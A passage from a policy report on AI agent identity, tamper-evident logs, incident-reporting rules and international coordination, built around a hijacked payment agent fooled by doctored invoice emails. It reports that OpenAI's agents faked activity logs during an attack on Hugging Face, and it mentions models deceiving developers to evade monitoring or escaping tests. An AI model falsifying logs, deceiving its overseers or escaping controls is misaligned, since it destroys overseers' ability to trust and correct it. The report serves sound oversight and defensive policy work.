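If the provider later rewrites entry 2 to claim that the owner confirmed the new details, the entry's fingerprint changes to, say, 19bd, which no longer matches the c40a stored in entry 3. The provider could hide this by recalculating entry 3 and everything after it, so somebody else has to hold a copy of a later fingerprint. If the system had sent 5e97 to the bank with the payment order, the bank could expose the change without seeing the furniture maker's emails.

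Chaining log entries preserves whatever was first recorded, even if it was false. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, and chaining would have preserved the fake entries. The software that runs the agent's tools should therefore write the log, and the agent should be unable to write to it. Actions that bypass this software leave no entry, so investigators still need to compare the log with outside records, such as bank statements.

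### Which checks would have stopped the redirected payment

With all these tools in place, most would still have let the first payment through.

| Check | Effect on the first payment | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bank verifies the agent's identity | None, because the agent is genuine | Shows whose agent ordered the payment |
| Agent's software accepts new bank details only with the supplier's signature | Stops it, unless the thief has the supplier's key | Leaves a record of the attempt |
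| Bank pays only accounts on the owner's signed list | Stops it | Alerts the owner to the attempt |
| Limit of 5,000 euros per invoice | None | Caps the loss on each invoice |
| Authorisation expires at 18:00 | None, if the email arrives during the day | Stops later payments until the owner renews it |
| Owner revokes the authorisation | None, because nobody has noticed the theft | Stops the next payment |
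| Chained log | None | Shows how the theft happened and supports a claim for compensation |

The two checks that work both concern the recipient of the money, whereas most proposals for agent identity focus on identifying the agent that pays. If a supervisor could require only one measure for payment agents, the signed list of accounts would probably be the best choice. It would add little work for a small firm, since suppliers seldom change their bank details and a person would have to approve only those changes. The list would still fail if the owner believed a fake request and signed the thief's account onto it.

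### What is in use and what is only proposed

China has the most complete scheme designed for agents. On 26 June 2026 its standards authorities announced GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part national standard on how agents connect. The parts cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of agents' abilities, ways for agents to find one another, interaction, and tool use.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes a registration service that verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials. The service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the agent's identity. Two agents must verify each other before they interact, so a timber supplier's agent would also have to prove its identity. But the thief in the example sent an ordinary email, so the standard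 would have helped only if the purchasing agent had refused to take bank details from email.

The "Z" in the standard's name marks it as guidance. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, the authorities plan to make the identity-code part mandatory after trials. The *Securities Times*'s *智能体互联“国标”发布* (2026) reports that more than 50 companies were running pilots when the standard came out. In July organisers issued the first codes, about 2,000 of them, to agents in key industries, 央视新闻 reported. That number is enough to test a registry but is probably a tiny fraction of the agents in use. The seven parts also cover identity more thoroughly than logs, since a separate standard for auditing agents is still in preparation.

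NIST began in February, when Booth and colleagues asked the public how to identify agents, limit their authority and make their logs tamper-proof, and listed existing standards that might help. They limited the first stage to agents inside organisations and excluded unfamiliar agents from untrusted sources. This is a reasonable place to start, because a company controls its own systems, but it postpones the case in which agents interact and their owners don't know each other.

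The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. It is still inviting comments, and its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes the project as "potential". NIST intends eventually to publish a practical guide with worked examples built from commercial products.

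The OpenID Foundation has a large advantage because websites already use the standard it maintains, OpenID Connect. Its work on agents is less advanced. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) prepared *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for the foundation, working with its community group on AI identity and a Stanford research initiative. The report analyzes the problem but does not set a standard.

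In finance, "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their customers are. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) discusses a "know your agent" equivalent. Before or after a transaction, the parties should be able to establish who authorised the agent, what limits applied, whom it chose to deal with and whether it received what it paid for.

Gong expects agents to trade with one another first in decentralised finance, where programs on public blockchains provide financial services. Software with a digital wallet can already use these services without opening an account, whereas a bank would check the identity of the agent's owner and review who bears liability. Know-your-agent rules would therefore be easiest to enforce at banks, which already identify their customers, and hardest to enforce in decentralised finance, where they would add most.

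| Scheme | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | Logins and delegated access, designed for people and ordinary apps | In wide use |
| GB/Z 185-2026 (China) | Agents' identities, credentials, discovery and interaction | Published as guidance, with pilots under way |
| NIST project | Identity, authorisation and logging for agents inside organisations | Collecting comments |
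| OIDC-A | Extra fields for agents in OpenID Connect tokens | Proposal |
| X.509 agent profile | Agents' owners, abilities and limits, in the type of certificate that secures websites | One author's draft, which expires in January 2027 |
| Know your agent | Identity, limits and evidence for agents that pay | Proposal |

The certificate proposal in the table is *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026). Like the other drafts, it includes an address where others can check whether a credential has been revoked, so the designers broadly agree on what a credential should contain, but they have not agreed on its format or on who may issue it.

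### Why a verified agent may still be unsafe

An identity check establishes who is responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent works properly. Certificates could provide some of that information, for instance by recording that a laboratory had tested the agent against doctored invoices, but their reliability depends on the organisation that issues them.

Chan and colleagues cite the discouraging precedent of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy certificates to websites, often without checking their policies. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, apparently because dubious sites had more reason to want the certificate.

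The sample token in the OIDC-A proposal has a field for the agent's "trust level", with the value "verified". A bank could easily assume that more had been checked than actually was. A narrower statement giving the test used, its date and the version of the agent tested would be more useful. The issuer could withdraw that statement when the provider changed the model or added a tool.

### Agents whose owners avoid registration

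Criminals will not volunteer to register their agents. Chan and colleagues hope that pressure from the businesses agents deal with will partly make up for this. Web browsers warn users about sites without a secure connection, which gives honest sites a reason to have one, and businesses could similarly refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Unregistered agents might still exist, but fewer businesses would sell to them or sign contracts with them.

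A business can refuse unidentified agents only if it can tell that they are agents. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. NIST's specialists think the problem is hardest with consumers, who often give an agent their password. They conclude that people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

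*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without registering it in advance. An investigator puts a distinctive marker, called a canary, into material the agent will read. Companies that provide agents then search their records for the marker to identify the customer whose agent read it. In the paper's tests, simple word markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. Markers based on meaning survived paraphrasing, and attackers who filtered them out also made the agent worse at its task.

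This might have helped Hugging Face in July, when the company could not tell whose agents had broken in. But providers would have to agree to search their records, and a court or regulator might have to make them. The method also cannot trace someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer, because no provider would have records to search.

No registry or tracing method is likely to reach those agents reliably. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting reports from the people and businesses that encounter them, which may at least reveal a pattern. Otherwise, the systems that such agents try to enter have to protect themselves. For example, a bank that pays only listed accounts has the same protection against a registered agent, an unregistered one and a human thief with a stolen password.

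### Private lives in the logs

A complete log of a personal agent's work could contain its owner's medical appointments, debts and private messages, along with messages from other people. Even a list of the services an agent contacts can be revealing, and Chan and colleagues warn that a leak could help attackers identify valuable targets. They add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. An employee who used an agent to send documents to a journalist might not want a permanent, signed record of it.

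These are good reasons not to identify every agent for every purpose. A signed identity is much easier to justify when an agent moves money or makes a contract than when it looks up the symptoms of a disease. Chan and colleagues also doubt that linking agents to legal identities suits every use.

Where identification is justified, it need not be public. A number plate lets the police find a car's owner without displaying her name to other drivers. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the link between an agent and its owner, and reveal it when the law requires, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request the owner's identity and on what grounds.

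Access to the log could depend on what each party needs. The furniture maker should be able to read everything its own agent did. Its bank needs the authorisation and the payment order, but not the emails about timber prices. A regulator or court could use its legal powers to obtain more, and the system could log those requests too, so that the firm would eventually learn who had read its records.

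Chained hashes let a provider retain less data. The chain can store an email's hash while the text sits elsewhere, and the provider can later delete the text without breaking the chain. Short items such as account numbers need extra protection, because a snooper could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the item before hashing it prevents this, provided the string stays secret.

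Identity providers create a privacy problem, since a company that confirms an agent's identity at every service can learn a lot about its owner's life. South and colleagues describe an alternative, verifiable credentials, which let an agent show only the facts a service needs. The furniture maker's agent could prove that it had authority to order timber without revealing its spending limit, which would be useful to a supplier. However, developers have less experience with renewing and revoking these credentials on a large scale.

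### Incompatible national schemes

A European company that sells agents in China may soon need Chinese identity codes for them. SESEC warns that a mandatory standard would directly affect access to the Chinese market. If the United States and Europe settle on extensions of OpenID Connect, the company would have to maintain two identities for the same agent. Small providers might sell in only one of the two markets.

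China's industry ministry believes that foreign protocols for connecting agents, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs. China has published its standard in English, plans Russian and Arabic versions, and intends to promote it in South-East Asia. SESEC thinks China will very likely propose its protocols to international standards bodies.

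International work is at an early stage. In July, ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, the draft *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) expired in May 2026, and Sharif's certificate profile has no formal standing there.

Countries could avoid a split while keeping their own registries if they agreed on a few common fields, such as the responsible company, the agent's permissions, the expiry time and the address for checking revocation. Checking revocation across borders would probably be harder than agreeing on the fields. Before a German bank paid an invoice from a Chinese supplier's agent, a registration service in China would have to confirm within seconds that nobody had suspended the agent, and the bank would have to trust the reply.

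## Incident reporting, emergency powers and who would run a joint system

A registry can revoke a hijacked agent's credential within seconds, but first someone has to notice the attack and tell the registry. Other firms that run the same agent also need a warning before the attacker reaches them. Most countries still leave both tasks largely to the companies involved.

### What has to happen after an agent causes harm

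Suppose the thief who robbed the furniture maker sends the same doctored email to other customers of the same purchasing agent. A good response has six parts, some of which can overlap:

1. Detection: the timber supplier asks for its money, and the furniture maker finds the false bank details.
2. Containment: the furniture maker withdraws the agent's permission to pay and asks the bank to recall the transfer. It copies the logs before restoring the system, because restoring it could destroy evidence.
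3. Notice to an authority: the furniture maker or the agent's provider reports what happened and which agent was involved.
4. Warning to others: the authority or the provider describes the email to other customers and tells them to switch off automatic changes to bank details.
5. Repair: the provider changes the software so that it no longer accepts bank details from an email, and every customer checks its supplier file.
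6. Review: someone who did not design the repair tests it with new doctored emails and works out why the earlier checks failed.

After containment, the warning is most urgent. Current reporting rules include deadlines of four hours, 72 hours and 15 days. If the thief robs 20 firms an hour of 4,800 euros each, the losses reach 384,000 euros after four hours, 6.9 million after 72 hours and 34.6 million after 15 days. A notice on day 15 can still help with the review, but it is too late to serve as a warning.

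### What current rules require

The EU has two sets of deadlines for reporting incidents. *Article 73* of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers its signatories' most capable models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains a similar duty in *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, apply to network operators whether or not they use AI.

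| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Incident at a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure | National market-surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Covered if the system is high-risk |
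| EU code of practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days; five for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Covered only if the developer learns that its model was involved |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from model theft or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if life is at risk | No duty on the deployer, which may report voluntarily |
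| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority if life is at risk | No duty on the deployer, which may report voluntarily |
| China's cybersecurity measures | Serious network incident, such as a leak of over a million people's data | One hour for critical infrastructure; four hours for most other operators | Sector authority and police, or provincial cyberspace office | Covered if the deployer operates the affected network |

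The AI Act and the Chinese measures are the only rules in the table that place a duty on deployers. Under the AI Act, a European hotel chain that found its recruitment agent had unlawfully rejected applicants would have to tell the provider immediately and then the authority. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), notes that the Commission wrote its draft guidance for deployers as well as providers. Article 73 of the Act formally took effect in August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because it depends on the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 at the earliest.

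None of these rules would require a report about the furniture maker. Its purchasing agent is not high-risk, and a loss of 4,800 euros is far below the Chinese threshold. European data-protection law might require a report if the attack exposed personal data.

The American laws have very high reporting thresholds. Three of the four triggers require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. This helps explain why a Californian official said that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The fourth trigger, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, probably came closest to applying, because investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked some logs. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it occurs in a test designed to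 provoke it. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline will apply to equally few events.

The EU code is broader because a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report. A company must file an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, describing the harm, the victims and the chain of events. OpenAI says it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also tell downstream firms and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

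Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is models that companies use only internally. If the breach had involved only OpenAI's unreleased research model, the company could have argued that the reporting duty did not apply because the model was not on the market.

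A legal duty to report incidents does not ensure that companies file formal reports. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the missing report does not prove that OpenAI broke the law.

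The AI Office can also request information on its own initiative. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent these requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such questions help with a review, but the authority must first learn of an incident from someone else.

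California already has a confidential online portal where both developers and the public can submit reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The state may share reports with other government bodies but does not have to warn other companies, so a developer could repeat a mistake that the state had known about for months. The law (text at Counsel Stack, a legal database) exempts the reports from public-records requests and requires an annual summary with anonymous totals from January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. It is unclear what consequences the Californian reports will have, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

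### Who can order an agent to stop

Incident reports are of limited use in an emergency unless the regulator receiving them has the power to act. The AI Office can withdraw a product from the market, and the Chinese authorities plan recalls in sensitive sectors. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but gives the new office no express power to suspend a model after an incident. California's attorney general asked a court for an order against OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face breach. A court can hear both sides, but it would probably be too slow to stop a thief who is stealing from 20 firms an hour.

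An emergency order would do less damage if it were narrow. An authority could tell the provider of the purchasing agent to block all changes to bank details for 48 hours, while customers kept ordering timber and paying existing suppliers. Shutting down the whole agent would also stop the thefts, but thousands of firms might miss payments. The authority will sometimes be wrong, because it has to act before it has all the facts. The order should therefore expire automatically unless a regulator or court extends it, and the provider should be able to appeal and claim compensation for a reckless order.

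An order would achieve less against an open-weight model. An authority could tell websites to remove the model and ask banks to block a known attack, but existing copies could keep running. A quick public warning might therefore do more good.

### What aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

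The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons with the aviation regulator and the industry. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

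The rules on AI offer much weaker protection. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, so a company's lawyers will probably want to review them closely. The European Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure a company somewhat, but it does not protect the engineer who made the mistake.

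The EU code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Signatories report data on a near miss only if it appears connected to a serious incident. Under such a rule, United would not have had to report its narrow escape until after the TWA crash. With agents, a near miss might be an employee spotting the thief's bank details a minute before the agent pays. Nobody loses money, but the email is as useful a warning to other firms as it would have been if the payment had gone through.

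AI companies may have less reason than pilots to report dangers, because a pilot who ignores one may die in the next crash, while a company that hides a fault may keep a customer. Broad immunity could let companies avoid responsibility by filing a report. A sensible scheme would protect employees and firms that report near misses to a neutral body, but still require reports and allow victims' claims when harm occurs. Supervisors should interpret report totals carefully, because a rise in voluntary reports may only mean that people trust the system more.

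### A queue of unrepaired software flaws

People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maintainers privately and give them time to repair it, often 90 days, before publishing the details. An international catalogue, CVE, gives each publicly known flaw a number so that people know which flaw a warning refers to. The same system could cover a faulty payment tool used by agents, but prompt injection is harder to handle because the same trick may work on several companies' models and there may be no complete repair. A useful notice would then specify which permission deployers should remove in the meantime.

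This system is now under strain because AI finds flaws so quickly. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but that now means some 1,400 flaws, probably about twice as many as in the previous year.

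Repairs have not kept up with the flaws that AI finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded repair. The true share may be higher, since many reports could be recent and some maintainers may not have updated the ledger. Still, many maintainers are volunteers, and they have no more time to handle the extra reports.

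An AI incident authority could easily develop the same problem. If it received 50 reports a week and had enough staff to investigate 20, it would have a backlog of 1,560 after a year. Clearing that backlog would take another 78 weeks even if no new reports arrived. Lower reporting thresholds therefore make sense only with more staff and a quick way to sort reports. A report about an agent that can move money and is used by thousands of firms should go ahead of one about a badly worded email. The authority also needs to check that the provider has fixed the fault and that customers have installed the fix.

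### Three ways to run a joint system

A single national authority for AI security would give companies one place to report incidents and the public one body to hold responsible. Its staff could be on duty all night and could notice that incidents at a bank, a hospital and a furniture maker came from the same faulty tool. AI specialists are scarce, and a single team would make good use of them. Large developers have to share the costs of New York's new office, which is one way to fund such a body. They must also give the office the names of three contacts, which could save hours in an emergency.

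A hub would receive each report once, pass it to every regulator concerned and provide engineers to help them, while each regulator kept its own powers. One argument for this design is that existing regulators know their own sectors. A health regulator, for example, knows better than a general AI authority whether a hospital can safely switch off an agent that manages beds. Britain's DRCF is a loose version of a hub, but it cannot issue orders, and some developers have spoken to only some of its members. A single shared notice would reach them all. California and New York could also reduce duplicate reports, because both let their offices accept equivalent reports under federal rules.

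The third design has no central body. Authorities and companies would agree on common formats for reports, identities and logs, and their computers could exchange warnings within seconds. Countries could join without taking outside orders, which may make this the only design that both the United States and China would accept. Work on formats has begun, and the European Commission wants its reporting rules for high-risk systems to align with the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents.

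| Test | One national authority | Hub linking regulators | Common standards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One team can decide within hours | Warnings travel quickly, but regulators may disagree about an order | Warnings travel fastest, but nobody has to act on them |
| Expertise | Strong on AI, weaker on individual sectors | Strong on both if the hub has its own engineers | Scattered, with least in small countries |
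| Concentration of power | High: one body can stop services that millions use | Moderate: regulators keep separate powers | Low |
| Single point of failure | The authority and its secret files | The hub's systems, though regulators can still act alone | A flaw in a standard that everyone uses |

Relying on one body is risky. In April 2025, the American government extended its contract with MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, only hours before it was due to expire. A central AI authority could also lose its funding in a budget dispute, and it would be worse if attackers stole its list of unrepaired flaws. A government could also misuse emergency powers to shut down an agent that helped journalists or political opponents. Courts and automatic expiry dates for those powers reduce this danger but do not remove it.

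Common standards have a different weakness. If a purchasing agent were hijacked on a Saturday night, every bank and regulator might receive a correctly formatted warning, and each might assume that another would act. The DFSA's concern about shared dependencies also applies to all three designs. If the body coordinating the response runs on the same cloud service as the hijacked agents, one attack could disable both.

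A hub seems the best choice for a country that already has capable regulators. It would need staff on duty at all hours and the power to issue suspensions, which would lapse after perhaps 48 hours unless the responsible regulator confirmed them. A smaller country with few specialists might do better with one authority. Both designs need common standards. This judgement rests mostly on comparisons with other fields, because no country appears to have used any of the three designs in a large incident involving agents.

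### What exists across borders

The World Internet Conference's researchers make five proposals for joint action, and some are much closer to practical use than others:

- Model evaluation: countries would agree on test conditions and run joint tests. Government laboratories already do some of this, but the researchers see mutual recognition of results as a later step.
- Verification of commitments: outsiders would check companies' records, test how their systems behave and eventually use technical proof from the hardware. Today most outside inspectors still need the company's permission.
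- Incident response: countries would use common report fields, share near misses, name contacts with deadlines for replying, and hold joint exercises. The OECD framework already supplies a set of fields.
- Agents and open models: countries would set minimum rules on identity, permissions and stop conditions, and developers would release risky open models in phases. National guides cover parts of this, but no common rule binds the main developers.
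- Capacity building: richer countries would provide low-cost tools, training and materials in local languages. This can start without a treaty, although someone has to pay for upkeep.

The researchers do not speak for any government, and they name no single body to run the system they propose. A joint exercise would be a good first step because it needs no new law. They point to Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization tested how countries would share information and move staff in a health emergency. A similar exercise with a fictional hijacked agent would quickly show whether the contacts answer their phones and whether one country can read another's logs.

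The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If an American laboratory found another Chinese model escaping its tests, officials could use the channel to ask Beijing to contact the developer. Neither government appears to have published what counts as an incident or how quickly it must report one. The channel gives neither side any power over the other's companies, so its value will depend on whether officials share embarrassing information.

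Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already run joint tests, and in February 2026 the network published areas of agreement on automated evaluations. After an incident, members could try to reproduce the fault in several laboratories to help check whether a repair works. The network cannot order a company to make the repair, and China was not among its founding members.

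Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. The organisation's aims include safe and fair AI. At the conference that month, Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The organisation could eventually run such a system for its members, but for now it is mainly a place for them to negotiate one. It has no public record of handling an incident.

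### Minimum requirements

A joint system would need at least these parts. "Partly" means a version exists but is voluntary, narrow or not yet in force.

| Requirement | Does it exist anywhere? |
|---|---|
| Developers must report serious AI incidents by a fixed deadline | Yes, in California, though only for very severe events |
| Deployers must report serious incidents with ordinary agents | Partly: Chinese network operators report large cybersecurity incidents, and the EU duty covers only high-risk systems |
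| Members of the public can report an incident | Yes, in California |
| People can report near misses to a neutral body without fear of punishment | Yes in aviation, but no national scheme for AI agents is evident |
| Reports use common fields across countries | Partly: the OECD has published a framework |
| An authority must warn others who face the same danger | No specific duty for AI agents is evident; authorities issue warnings at their discretion |
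| An authority can suspend a dangerous function within hours, subject to expiry and appeal | Partly: the EU and China have powers to withdraw products, but no such short-term order for agents is evident |
| Different authorities can verify an agent's identity and read its logs | Partly: China is running pilots on identity |
| Funded staff investigate reports and check repairs | Partly: New York will charge large developers for its office |
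| A second body can take over if the main one fails | No arrangement for AI incidents is evident |
| Countries have named contacts, reply deadlines and regular exercises | Partly: the United States and China have agreed on a channel |
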